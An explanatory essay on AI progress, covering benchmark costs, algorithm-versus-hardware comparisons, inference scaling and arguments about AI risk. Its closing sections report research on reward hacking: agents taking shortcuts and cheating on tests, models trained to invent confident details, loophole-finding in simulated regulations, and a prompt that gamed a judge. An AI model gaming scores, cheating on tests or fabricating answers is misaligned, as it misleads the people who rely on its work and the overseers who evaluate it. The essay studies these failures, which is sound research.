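The scores of two and zero are weak evidence that Astra is the better model. If all 68 problems were equally hard, a model with a 3% chance on each would still score zero about 13% of the time. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence, because Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, each for less than $300, while the other models failed all eight of theirs. A larger budget doesn't explain the difference, since Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so $300 bought about half as many. Astra made better use of its tokens on these two problems, perhaps through better judgement or a better-organised search within its own reasoning.

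On the other three problems, the size of the search mattered. Epoch ran the benchmark before it knew Astra's prices and charged it at Sol's lower rates, so Astra's unsuccessful attempts actually cost about $550. In that run, Astra disproved problem 1 for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count this result in the score because it exceeded the limit. With the same model and attempts, a limit of $550 would have given a score of three. Astra was also shown the wrong remaining budget as it worked, and might have paced its work differently with the correct figure. Problems 548 and 571 each took several attempts and more than $300.

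The extra solutions were expensive. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or $10,000 per counted solution, while all the attempts combined cost over $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solution. Most of the extra money went on problems that Astra never solved. It completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, about three each. Three failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt, so some of these problems may need only a few more tries. Others may be beyond the model at any realistic budget, and the results don't show which problems are which. Because budgets and set-ups varied, the results also don't show whether it would be better to spend money on longer attempts or on more of them.

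A model that fails may still have had the right idea for a proof and run out of money while writing it up. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the solution relied on.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Epoch AI's regularly updated page for the benchmark, reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A different model, a larger search or both could therefore solve at least some of the problems that Astra had failed to solve. Epoch lists the outside solutions separately from its scores because they didn't follow the benchmark's rules, and a count of published proofs leaves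 out the failed attempts and the money spent.

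## Dividing past progress between better methods and more computation

A 2019 program usually runs on a 2019 machine. Comparing it with a 1999 program on a 1999 machine shows the total progress, but not how much of it came from the program. A *crossed comparison* also runs the old program on the new machine and the new program on the old one.

### Twenty years of logic solvers

SAT is the problem of finding true and false values for variables that make a logical formula true, or showing that none exist. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) compares three old solvers and three modern ones on a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 formulas. The table shows the average share of formulas solved.

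| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 26.3% | 40.0% |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 46.8% | 95.5% |

Fichte and colleagues compared new solvers on an old machine with old solvers on a new one. The new solvers solved 46.8% of the formulas and the old ones 40.0%. But if a formula counts as solved when any of a group's three solvers succeeds, both groups solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

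The other two cells complicate that conclusion. Switching to modern solvers on the old machine adds 20.5 percentage points, and switching to the new machine with the old solvers adds 13.7. Making both changes adds 69.2, about twice the sum of the separate gains. The solvers' share of the progress is therefore 30% if we upgrade them first and 80% if we upgrade the machine first.

A set of solvers written by the computer scientist Donald Knuth shows how the benefits of a better method and a newer machine can depend on each other. His simplest solver can run with or without a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search begins. On the old machine, it solved 6 formulas without the preprocessor and 4 with it, so the preprocessor would have seemed useless to a researcher in 1999. On the new machine, it solved 4 without the preprocessor and 45 with it.

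Programmers also write for the machines they have. MapleSat19, which won a major SAT contest in 2019, solved 195 formulas on the new machine but only 77 on the old one, the fewest of the three modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is partly responsible. If so, the experiment understates how well a solver written for a 1999 machine with today's knowledge could perform.

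### Why the credit has no unique split

Upgrades can seem to depend on each other even when each has the same effect everywhere. Suppose a new machine runs any program ten times as fast, and a new program needs a tenth of the computation on any machine. Of 100 tasks, the old program on the old machine finishes 10 within the time limit. It would need up to 10 times the limit for another 20, and between 10 and 100 times the limit for the other 70. The results would be:

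| Tasks solved (invented numbers) | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 10 | 30 |
| New program | 30 | 100 |

Whichever upgrade comes first adds 20 tasks, and the other then adds 70. The new program therefore gets 22% of the credit if it comes first and 78% if second. Averaging the two orders gives each upgrade half the credit. The same method gives the solvers 55% of the SAT gain. Averaging is a reasonable convention, but no experiment could confirm the split, because 70 of the 100 tasks need both upgrades.

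The shares also depend on how hard the tasks are. Suppose the old program on the old machine solves 80 of the 100 tasks in an easier set, and the other 20 need up to 10 times the limit. Either upgrade alone would solve all 100, so the whole gain could be credited to either one. Fichte and colleagues had to choose formulas that were neither too easy nor too large. Their modern test solver finished nearly all the formulas in a collection from the early 1990s in under a second, while some recent formulas couldn't run on the old machine because of their size.

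Measuring speed instead of tasks solved gives a simpler answer in the invented example, because each upgrade makes the work ten times faster on either set. With real solvers, though, time limits distort speed measurements too. If a test stops after an hour, an old solver that would need 100 hours is recorded as taking one, so a new solver that needs a minute appears 60 times faster instead of 6,000.

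### Methods that aren't heuristics

Better methods include much more than better heuristics. A SAT solver searches by guessing a value for one variable after another. It uses *propagation* to work out what each guess implies. For example, if the formula requires "A or B" and the solver has set A to false, B must be true. When guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver uses *clause learning* to identify which ones caused it and add a rule against repeating that combination. Modern solvers also simplify formulas before and during the search, restart often, and use data structures that reduce the work of each step.

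Only the solver's rule for choosing which variable to guess next is a heuristic. Propagation and clause learning remove candidates that the solver would otherwise have to examine. Better data structures let it examine more candidates per second, just as a faster machine would. So when a crossed comparison shows a gain from software, part of that gain may come from wider coverage.

Solvers for mixed-integer programming, which companies use for scheduling and routing, combine search with similar methods. Suppose a firm wants the cheapest fleet of trucks that can handle its deliveries. The solver first allows fractions, which makes the problem a much easier *linear program*, and gets an answer of 3.4 trucks. It then splits the problem into two branches, one with at most three trucks and one with at least four. The solver discards a branch if its lowest cost, even with fractions allowed, is higher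 than the cost of a whole-number plan it has already found. Faster linear programming speeds up every step of this search, and a tighter estimate of each branch's lowest cost lets the solver discard more branches.

Koch and colleagues (2022) compared linear and mixed-integer solvers from 2020 with solvers from around 2001. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) cites their study, reviews several areas of computing, and finds that better algorithms often had about the same effect as doubling the available computation every one to two years, though some areas stagnated.

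*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) discusses a longer record for commercial linear-programming solvers. With hardware held fixed, the solvers improved faster than Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, for 21 years. The chief executive of Gurobi, which sells one of the solvers, ran the analysis and had an incentive to find large gains. But the tests had a time limit, which probably made the older solvers look better than they were.

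### Old chess programs on new machines

Rebel 6, a 1990s chess program, was rated 2,415 on a Pentium PC. Stockfish 13 is rated about 3,630 on a PC from 2020, which is 1,215 points higher. A test published with *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) ran both programs on the same modern server. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and lost the rest, which implies a rating gap of 941 points. The software therefore accounts for 77% of the 1,215-point gain, and the hardware for the remaining 274 points, or 23%.

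The hardware's share is calculated by subtraction, so any error in the ratings changes it. The match result has a 63-point margin of error, which means the share could be anywhere from 17% to 28%. In addition, Rebel's original rating comes from a 1996 list, whose ratings may not be comparable with modern ones.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that Stockfish 8's rating fell from about 3,400 to about 3,000 when it was limited to the computation of a 1997 PC. Modern hardware therefore added about 400 points to Stockfish's rating, compared with 274 to Rebel's. The versions and dates differ, so this is only weak evidence that newer programs make better use of fast machines.

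In *The future of computer chess*, Schröder (2025) discusses a program of his that reached a rating of about 1,950 on a 5 MHz processor. He thinks modern search techniques would add only about 100 points on that machine. These techniques mostly skip unpromising moves or search them less deeply, and they gain most of their strength at depths that a machine examining 500 to 600 positions per second can't reach.

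Another measure of progress is how much extra computation an old program needs to match a new one. In the same discussion, syzygy (2025) describes a test in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, lost badly to a 2020 version of Stockfish despite having 1,000 times as much thinking time on the same hardware. That version of Stockfish had no neural network, so its advantage came from its search and hand-written evaluation.

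Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a more careful version of these tests in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He suggested matching the old machine's memory as well as its speed, and choosing the modern program that works best on a very small computer, even if another is stronger on a large one. This would avoid the problem that MapleSat19 had on the 1999 PC.

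### Longer answers from reasoning models

A language model can use more computation on the same machine by writing a longer answer. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, argues that most of the resulting improvement comes from the extra length. (*Inference* is the computation a model uses to answer, as opposed to the computation used to train it.)

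Ord compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with an earlier Sonnet model that he assumes it was built from. He drew a trend line through Sonnet 3.7's scores at several answer lengths and used it to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would score if its answers were as short as the earlier model's. The difference between the two models' scores at that length is the gain from training. He attributed the rest of Sonnet 3.7's lead to longer answers.

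| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier divided the gain about equally between training and longer output. They measured the effect of training by switching off Sonnet 3.7's reasoning. But Ord points out that its answers were still about twice as long as the earlier model's, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

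Ord's method covers only three of the four combinations of model and answer length. It leaves out the earlier model writing answers up to 30 times as long. If that model couldn't have used the extra tokens, all 34 points on MATH would be due to training. Ord says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use long reasoning productively. His figures show how much of the improvement disappears when answers are short, but they don't show that the earlier model could have made the same gain by writing more.

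Ord's main concern is cost, and that argument doesn't depend on how we divide the credit. A developer pays for training once, but pays for longer answers every time someone uses the model. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates how the two compare, using charts OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. On AIME problems, 100 times as much inference raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Extending that trend, Ord calculates that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

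By the same rule, increasing reinforcement learning tenfold helps about as much as tripling inference. The gain from training was much larger in Hex, where a tenfold increase could replace about a fifteenfold increase in search, though that figure covers all of a network's training. Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because it used so little computation compared with the initial stage of training. Once the two stages use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the computation for the whole training run by 5.5. Ord concludes that developers will increasingly have to rely on longer answers.

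### How long the extra cost lasts

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer answers, but argues that they don't stay expensive for long. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Because its tokens were more expensive, the total cost fell by a smaller factor, about three in eight months. Epoch estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by a factor of roughly 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

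*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds the same range across benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. It attributes the fall in prices to economic forces and better hardware as well as better algorithms, so better methods explain only part of it. The forum post *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* bases its estimate on two coding benchmarks, and that rate would mean a 64-fold fall each year. The rate evidently varies a lot with the benchmark and the level of performance.

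Epoch admits that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. Developers often train small, cheap models to imitate large ones, and these models tend to do better on benchmarks than on other work. Epoch also doubts Ord's figure of 10,000, because he read it from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. A better training algorithm could change the slope considerably. In one study that Epoch cites, performance improved more than twice as fast with a newer algorithm as with GRPO, though the study used far less computation than o1 did.

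Rising costs may also mean that models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a model does a one-hour task for $1 and its successor does a ten-hour task for $10, the successor costs more per task but is just as competitive with human labour. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks in this way, but its charts use invented data.

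Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) reports data on almost the same measure. He used a chart from METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete, and divided each model's cost by the hours a person would need. At their most economical task lengths, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 per hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. They cost much more near their limits, where GPT-5 rose from about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350. Models that could do longer tasks also tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence because the chart covers few models and may overstate OpenAI's prices severalfold.

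These are costs at launch, so they are compatible with Epoch's finding that prices later fall. Suppose the launch price of the newest capability triples each year, and the price of any existing capability falls fivefold a year. A user with a fixed budget can eventually afford every capability, but the wait grows by about eight months each year. If prices fall tenfold a year, the wait grows by about six months each year. In either case, practical use would fall further behind the best results, as Ord predicts, even though no particular capability stayed expensive. A user whose budget grew with the size of the tasks would fall behind more slowly.

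Ord said in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026) that he expects appreciable slowing only from 2027. He also expects that METR's measurements could keep rising partly because of higher spending on inference. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while the chips' computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Developers can therefore generate more or longer answers than chip growth alone would allow.

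### Longer reasoning and more plans

A longer answer doesn't necessarily examine more candidate plans. One model might use 10,000 tokens to write out a single proof, while another uses them to try twenty ideas at 500 tokens each. Extra tokens can also go into checking a result or correcting a mistake, and plans for harder tasks often have more steps. In the 4-in-a-row games, most of the search that models wrote down looked only one move ahead.

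The shape of a performance curve doesn't show whether a model uses extra tokens more effectively than brute-force sampling would. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that o1 improves with more computation much as a model does when it simply draws more samples. Over most of the useful range, both give a nearly straight line when computation is plotted on a logarithmic axis. The essay tentatively suggests that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI's published data provide little evidence either way.

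The gain at equal length isn't purely a gain in guidance either, because a model that learns to write more concisely can widen its search by fitting more alternatives into the same number of tokens. Turning Ord's division into one between guidance and coverage would require counting the distinct plans each model considers at each answer length.

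## What the answer changes in arguments about AI risk

Some arguments about AI risk assume that a capable system compares a very large number of plans. A few of these plans will probably score well for reasons nobody intended, and the system will tend to choose them. If a system instead generates a few plans from learned habits, rare scoring errors matter less, and the risk depends more on which plans those habits tend to produce.

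Suppose one plan in 10,000 is harmful but gets the top score by mistake. A system that compares three randomly drawn plans will choose a harmful one 0.03% of the time, while a system that compares 10,000 will do so 63% of the time. But if training has raised the share of such plans to three in ten, a system that compares only three will choose a harmful one 66% of the time.

### Searching all plans for the highest score

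In 2022, Alex Turner criticised AI designs that pair an actor, which proposes plans, with a grader, which scores them. Suppose the grader scores each plan by predicting how many diamonds it will produce. An actor that optimizes only for its score will not favor plans that make diamonds over plans that fool the grader. If it searches all possible plans for the highest score, it is searching for the grader's worst errors. Turner was about 95% confident that developers won't train a grader that can withstand an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the grader is somewhat smarter.

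Turner doesn't object to thinking of a few plans and picking the one that feels best, which is different from searching for whatever plan would feel best of all. He imagines a schoolchild who cares about doing what his mother would *judge* to be hard work. This child gains by fooling her. A second child cares about working hard, and he walks away from friends discussing a video game because he expects the conversation to distract him in class. He can still misjudge a plan, but he has no reason to look for plans he would misjudge.

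Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that instilling values can also go wrong. The mother might produce a child who values difficult challenges and, without trying to fool anyone, takes increasingly hard courses and gets worse grades. Shah also argued that considering only two or three plans provides no safety by itself, because we still have to ask how the system generated them.

Turner and Shah disagree about whether slightly wrong values are as dangerous as a slightly wrong grader. Turner thinks they are much less dangerous, because an agent that values diamonds wants to avoid mistakes about what counts as a diamond. Shah thinks such an agent could still exploit its own mistakes. While looking for cheaper ways to make diamonds, it might consider methods that add impurities, and so test how impure a stone can be before it no longer counts as a diamond. Experiments on search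 can't settle this, because they measure which plans a system produces, not what it is trying to achieve. They support the narrower claim that picking the highest-scoring candidate from a larger pool can make results worse, as the over-optimisation curves for best-of-n showed.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) studies a similar problem in planners that use a learned model to predict outcomes. It calls a world model exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. When the set is finite, some conditions rule out the equivalent problem for flawed rewards, but the paper finds none that do so for flawed world models. Limiting the number of policies therefore doesn't guarantee safety, although the theorem doesn't establish how often a planner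 would act on a wrong ranking. Planning less far ahead can help, since the paper derives a horizon within which a planner can avoid exploitation under a looser definition of the term.

### Planning without listing plans

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks many people wrongly picture search as generating complete plans and throwing most of them away. People rarely plan like this. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour, then choose the shop nearest to where they will be at that time. They can leave the exact route for later and ignore the space in the car boot. Each decision rules out a huge number of plans that they never have to consider.

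Wentworth uses *general-purpose search* to mean any process that accepts a wide range of goals and returns a plan for the one it is given. It can be efficient because it can derive its own heuristics by temporarily ignoring some of a problem's constraints. For example, ignoring the walls of a maze gives straight-line distance as a heuristic for any start and finish. The process can also apply itself to smaller problems, such as finding a free hour.

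Automated planners show that this account is partly right. FF derives a heuristic in this way for any goal that a user can write in PDDL. But planners that use FF still examine many states, and ignoring a constraint can hide the main difficulty, as it did with the single-use spanners. Greedy search solved far more tasks with the heuristics that DeepSeek R1 wrote for individual domains than with FF, so specialised heuristics can be much better than a general one. However, a language model that can write a good heuristic for each new domain is a general source of heuristics, which fits Wentworth's broader claim.

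### Whether training favours search

A common argument is that training tends to produce networks that search internally. Storing the right action for every situation takes a lot of space, whereas storing a search procedure and a simple goal takes much less. If training favours compact solutions, it may produce a system that searches for ways to achieve a goal, and that goal may differ from the one the developers intended.

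In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Ivan Vendrov argues that compactness matters less than this argument assumes. Human programmers value short programs because their time is expensive and computer time is cheap. A neural network has a fixed size and a fixed amount of computation for each output. Vendrov's example is a network with at most 50 sequential steps and 100 million multiplications and additions per step. A search procedure would save space, which such a network already has, and use computation that the network needs for other things.

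He allows for exceptions. A random maze has few patterns to learn, so a network may have to search. Evolution also had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, so human brains may be a poor guide to what training produces. His argument also doesn't rule out goal-directed systems that work without search, such as a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and acts on the difference.

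Wentworth answered that Vendrov's argument applies to brute-force search, and that good general-purpose methods spend little of their effort enumerating actions. Vendrov replied that he wouldn't call a process that evaluates a few dozen possibilities "very search-like". So they partly disagree about what "search" means. Wentworth's meaning is more useful for arguments about risk, because a system that can plan effectively for any goal could be dangerous even if it compares very few plans.

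Chess networks provide some evidence about whether trained networks search internally. Vendrov was unsure whether AlphaZero's policy network, which had learned to imitate the results of a search, also searched when used alone, but he expected that it didn't. Researchers have since found learned look-ahead in Leela's policy network, so training can produce some internal planning within a fixed number of layers. But that network plans only to win at chess, and the experiments don't show that it contains a search process that could be given a different goal.

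### Redirecting a search

Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* depends on a trained system containing a general-purpose search that takes a goal as an input. If it does, researchers who could read the system's internals might find the goal and replace it with a better one.

Shah objected that this may leave most of the problem unsolved. A model that can do 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or a million, but most of the work would be in generating them. A new goal might change which plan the model chooses without changing which plans it generates.

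Another commenter argued that if someone changed Stockfish's goal from winning to having as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but its evaluation and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. On the delivery map, the dispatcher's policy would likewise still put 70% on the market road after the parcel's address changed. The straight-line heuristic would adjust immediately, because the program calculates it from the address.

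Wentworth answered that a general-purpose search would rely on heuristics that depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Shah accepted that redirecting the search might work in a system built this way, but he expected real systems to be more specialised. The record of game programs supports Shah's view, because much of their progress came from policies and evaluations that help with only one goal, though general planners such as FF are evidence for Wentworth's. None of the experiments on game networks changed the goal while keeping the learned heuristics, so they don't directly test how much a redirected search would lose.

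Language models already accept new goals through their prompts. In a later discussion of OpenAI's reasoning models, Shah agreed that people can redirect such systems by changing the prompt or the evaluator. He didn't take this as evidence that a model has an explicit internal goal that researchers could replace. He said that if changing the prompt still worked for superintelligent systems, alignment would turn out not to be a problem.

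### More samples compared with more training

The experimental record bears most directly on the premise that more optimisation finds more of a scorer's errors. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, compared two ways of optimising for a reward model's scores, using language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. One was best-of-n with up to 256 answers per question, and the other was reinforcement learning. They used the average of two larger reward models to represent true quality, and calculated

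1 − (gain in true quality) / (gain in score)

If the score rises by 1 standard deviation and true quality rises by 0.6, then 40% of the gain in score is not matched by a gain in true quality.

| Method | Empty share of the gain |
|---|---|
| Best of 64 answers, reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons | 42% |
| Best of 64 answers, 20,000 comparisons | 25% |
| Best of 64 answers, 80,000 comparisons | 17% |
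| Reinforcement learning, 600 steps | 41% to 66% |

Training looks worse than sampling here, but it also optimised much harder. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far a model's answers have moved from their starting distribution. For best-of-n, it is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 4.5 with 256 answers. The trained models reached values as high as 64, which best-of-n would need more than 10^28 answers per question to match. In one training run, the empty share was only 7% after 50 steps and rose to 39% after 600. Much of the difference between sampling and training may therefore come from how far each one moved the answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites results showing that best-of-n becomes equivalent, in the limit, to reinforcement learning with a constraint on KL divergence.

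However, distance alone isn't enough to predict the damage. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a small change can make an existing error much more common, while a large change may lead to answers that the scorer judges correctly. The damage depends on where the scorer's errors are and which of them the method can reach.

Wang and colleagues also found that training with different reward models produced different habits. Neither of the two reward models they used could check facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the other to signs of diligence, such as advice on how to look up an answer. The researchers asked each trained model ordinary factual questions, then questions about things that don't exist, such as invented studies and towns.

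| Model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen, trained for confident details | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen, trained for signs of diligence | 67% | 17% |
| Llama, before training | 21% | 95% |
| Llama, trained for confident details | 10% | 100% |
| Llama, trained for signs of diligence | 98% | 30% |

Both habits existed before training, and training mainly changed how common they were. This resembles the sharpening that other researchers found when they trained models on problems with checkable answers. By contrast, the models' tendency to follow a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed. The reward models neither rewarded nor penalised it. These results support Shah's point about small numbers of plans, because after training even a single answer was likely to show whichever habit the reward model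 favoured.

True quality mostly levelled off during training and fell by at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Quality fell more in an exploratory run with a looser penalty than in runs with stricter ones. Larger models might behave differently.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with flawed rewards also creates new failures. In one test on questions about charts, the reward scored only the format of the answer. Training multiplied the reward by 4.7 but accuracy by only 1.1. Showing that a failure is new is as hard as showing that a solution is new, because the starting model might also have produced it given enough samples.

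### Equal numbers of attempts

*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compares reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, giving each the same number of attempts to find known loopholes in simulated systems of rules. With a 30-billion-parameter model and rules based on real regulations, reinforcement learning found 61% of the loopholes and best-of-n found 54%. A third method told the model which loopholes it had already used, as the reinforcement learning method did, but didn't train it. That method found 43%, so the information alone doesn't explain the advantage of training. Reinforcement learning was also somewhat more precise, with 91% of its strategies matching a known loophole, compared with 84% for best-of-n.

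Training and best-of-n differ more after the search ends. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, each training run generated about 307,000 answers, slightly more than the 256,000 needed to draw 256 answers to each of 1,000 test questions. But the trained model shows its new habits whenever someone uses it, while best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. These habits can also appear in other tasks. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in a simple programming setting where cheating was possible, then tested them on harder problems from LeetCode. The worst model cheated in 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests.

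Exploits can persist without any change to a model's weights. In an evolutionary search, a program with a falsely high score can become the parent of many later programs. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) uses a separate agent to inspect high-scoring programs and keep suspicious ones from becoming parents. Prompts can also preserve an exploit. Wahi describes a revised prompt that raised a judge's pass rate from 23% to 80% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects stayed the same.

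### Exploits within a single run

Current agents often exploit flawed scoring even when no outside program generates many candidates for them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) placed optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and seven agents took them in 57% of runs on average. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models to study the effect of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, which had more reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this evidence suggestive. R1-Zero also reasons for much longer before it acts, so its higher rate could come from a learned habit, a larger search within each attempt, or both.

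*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found signs of both. Agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and could remember earlier games. The three models that cheated often needed several games to discover how, so the first exploit depended partly on having enough attempts. After that, their memory of earlier games made them much more likely to cheat again, and they almost always did. Two other models never cheated in this test.

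More capable models don't always cheat more. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time on a set of programming problems, and a downward trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. Models tended to cheat less on benchmarks they could solve honestly, so the paper can't rule out that cheating has moved to harder tasks.
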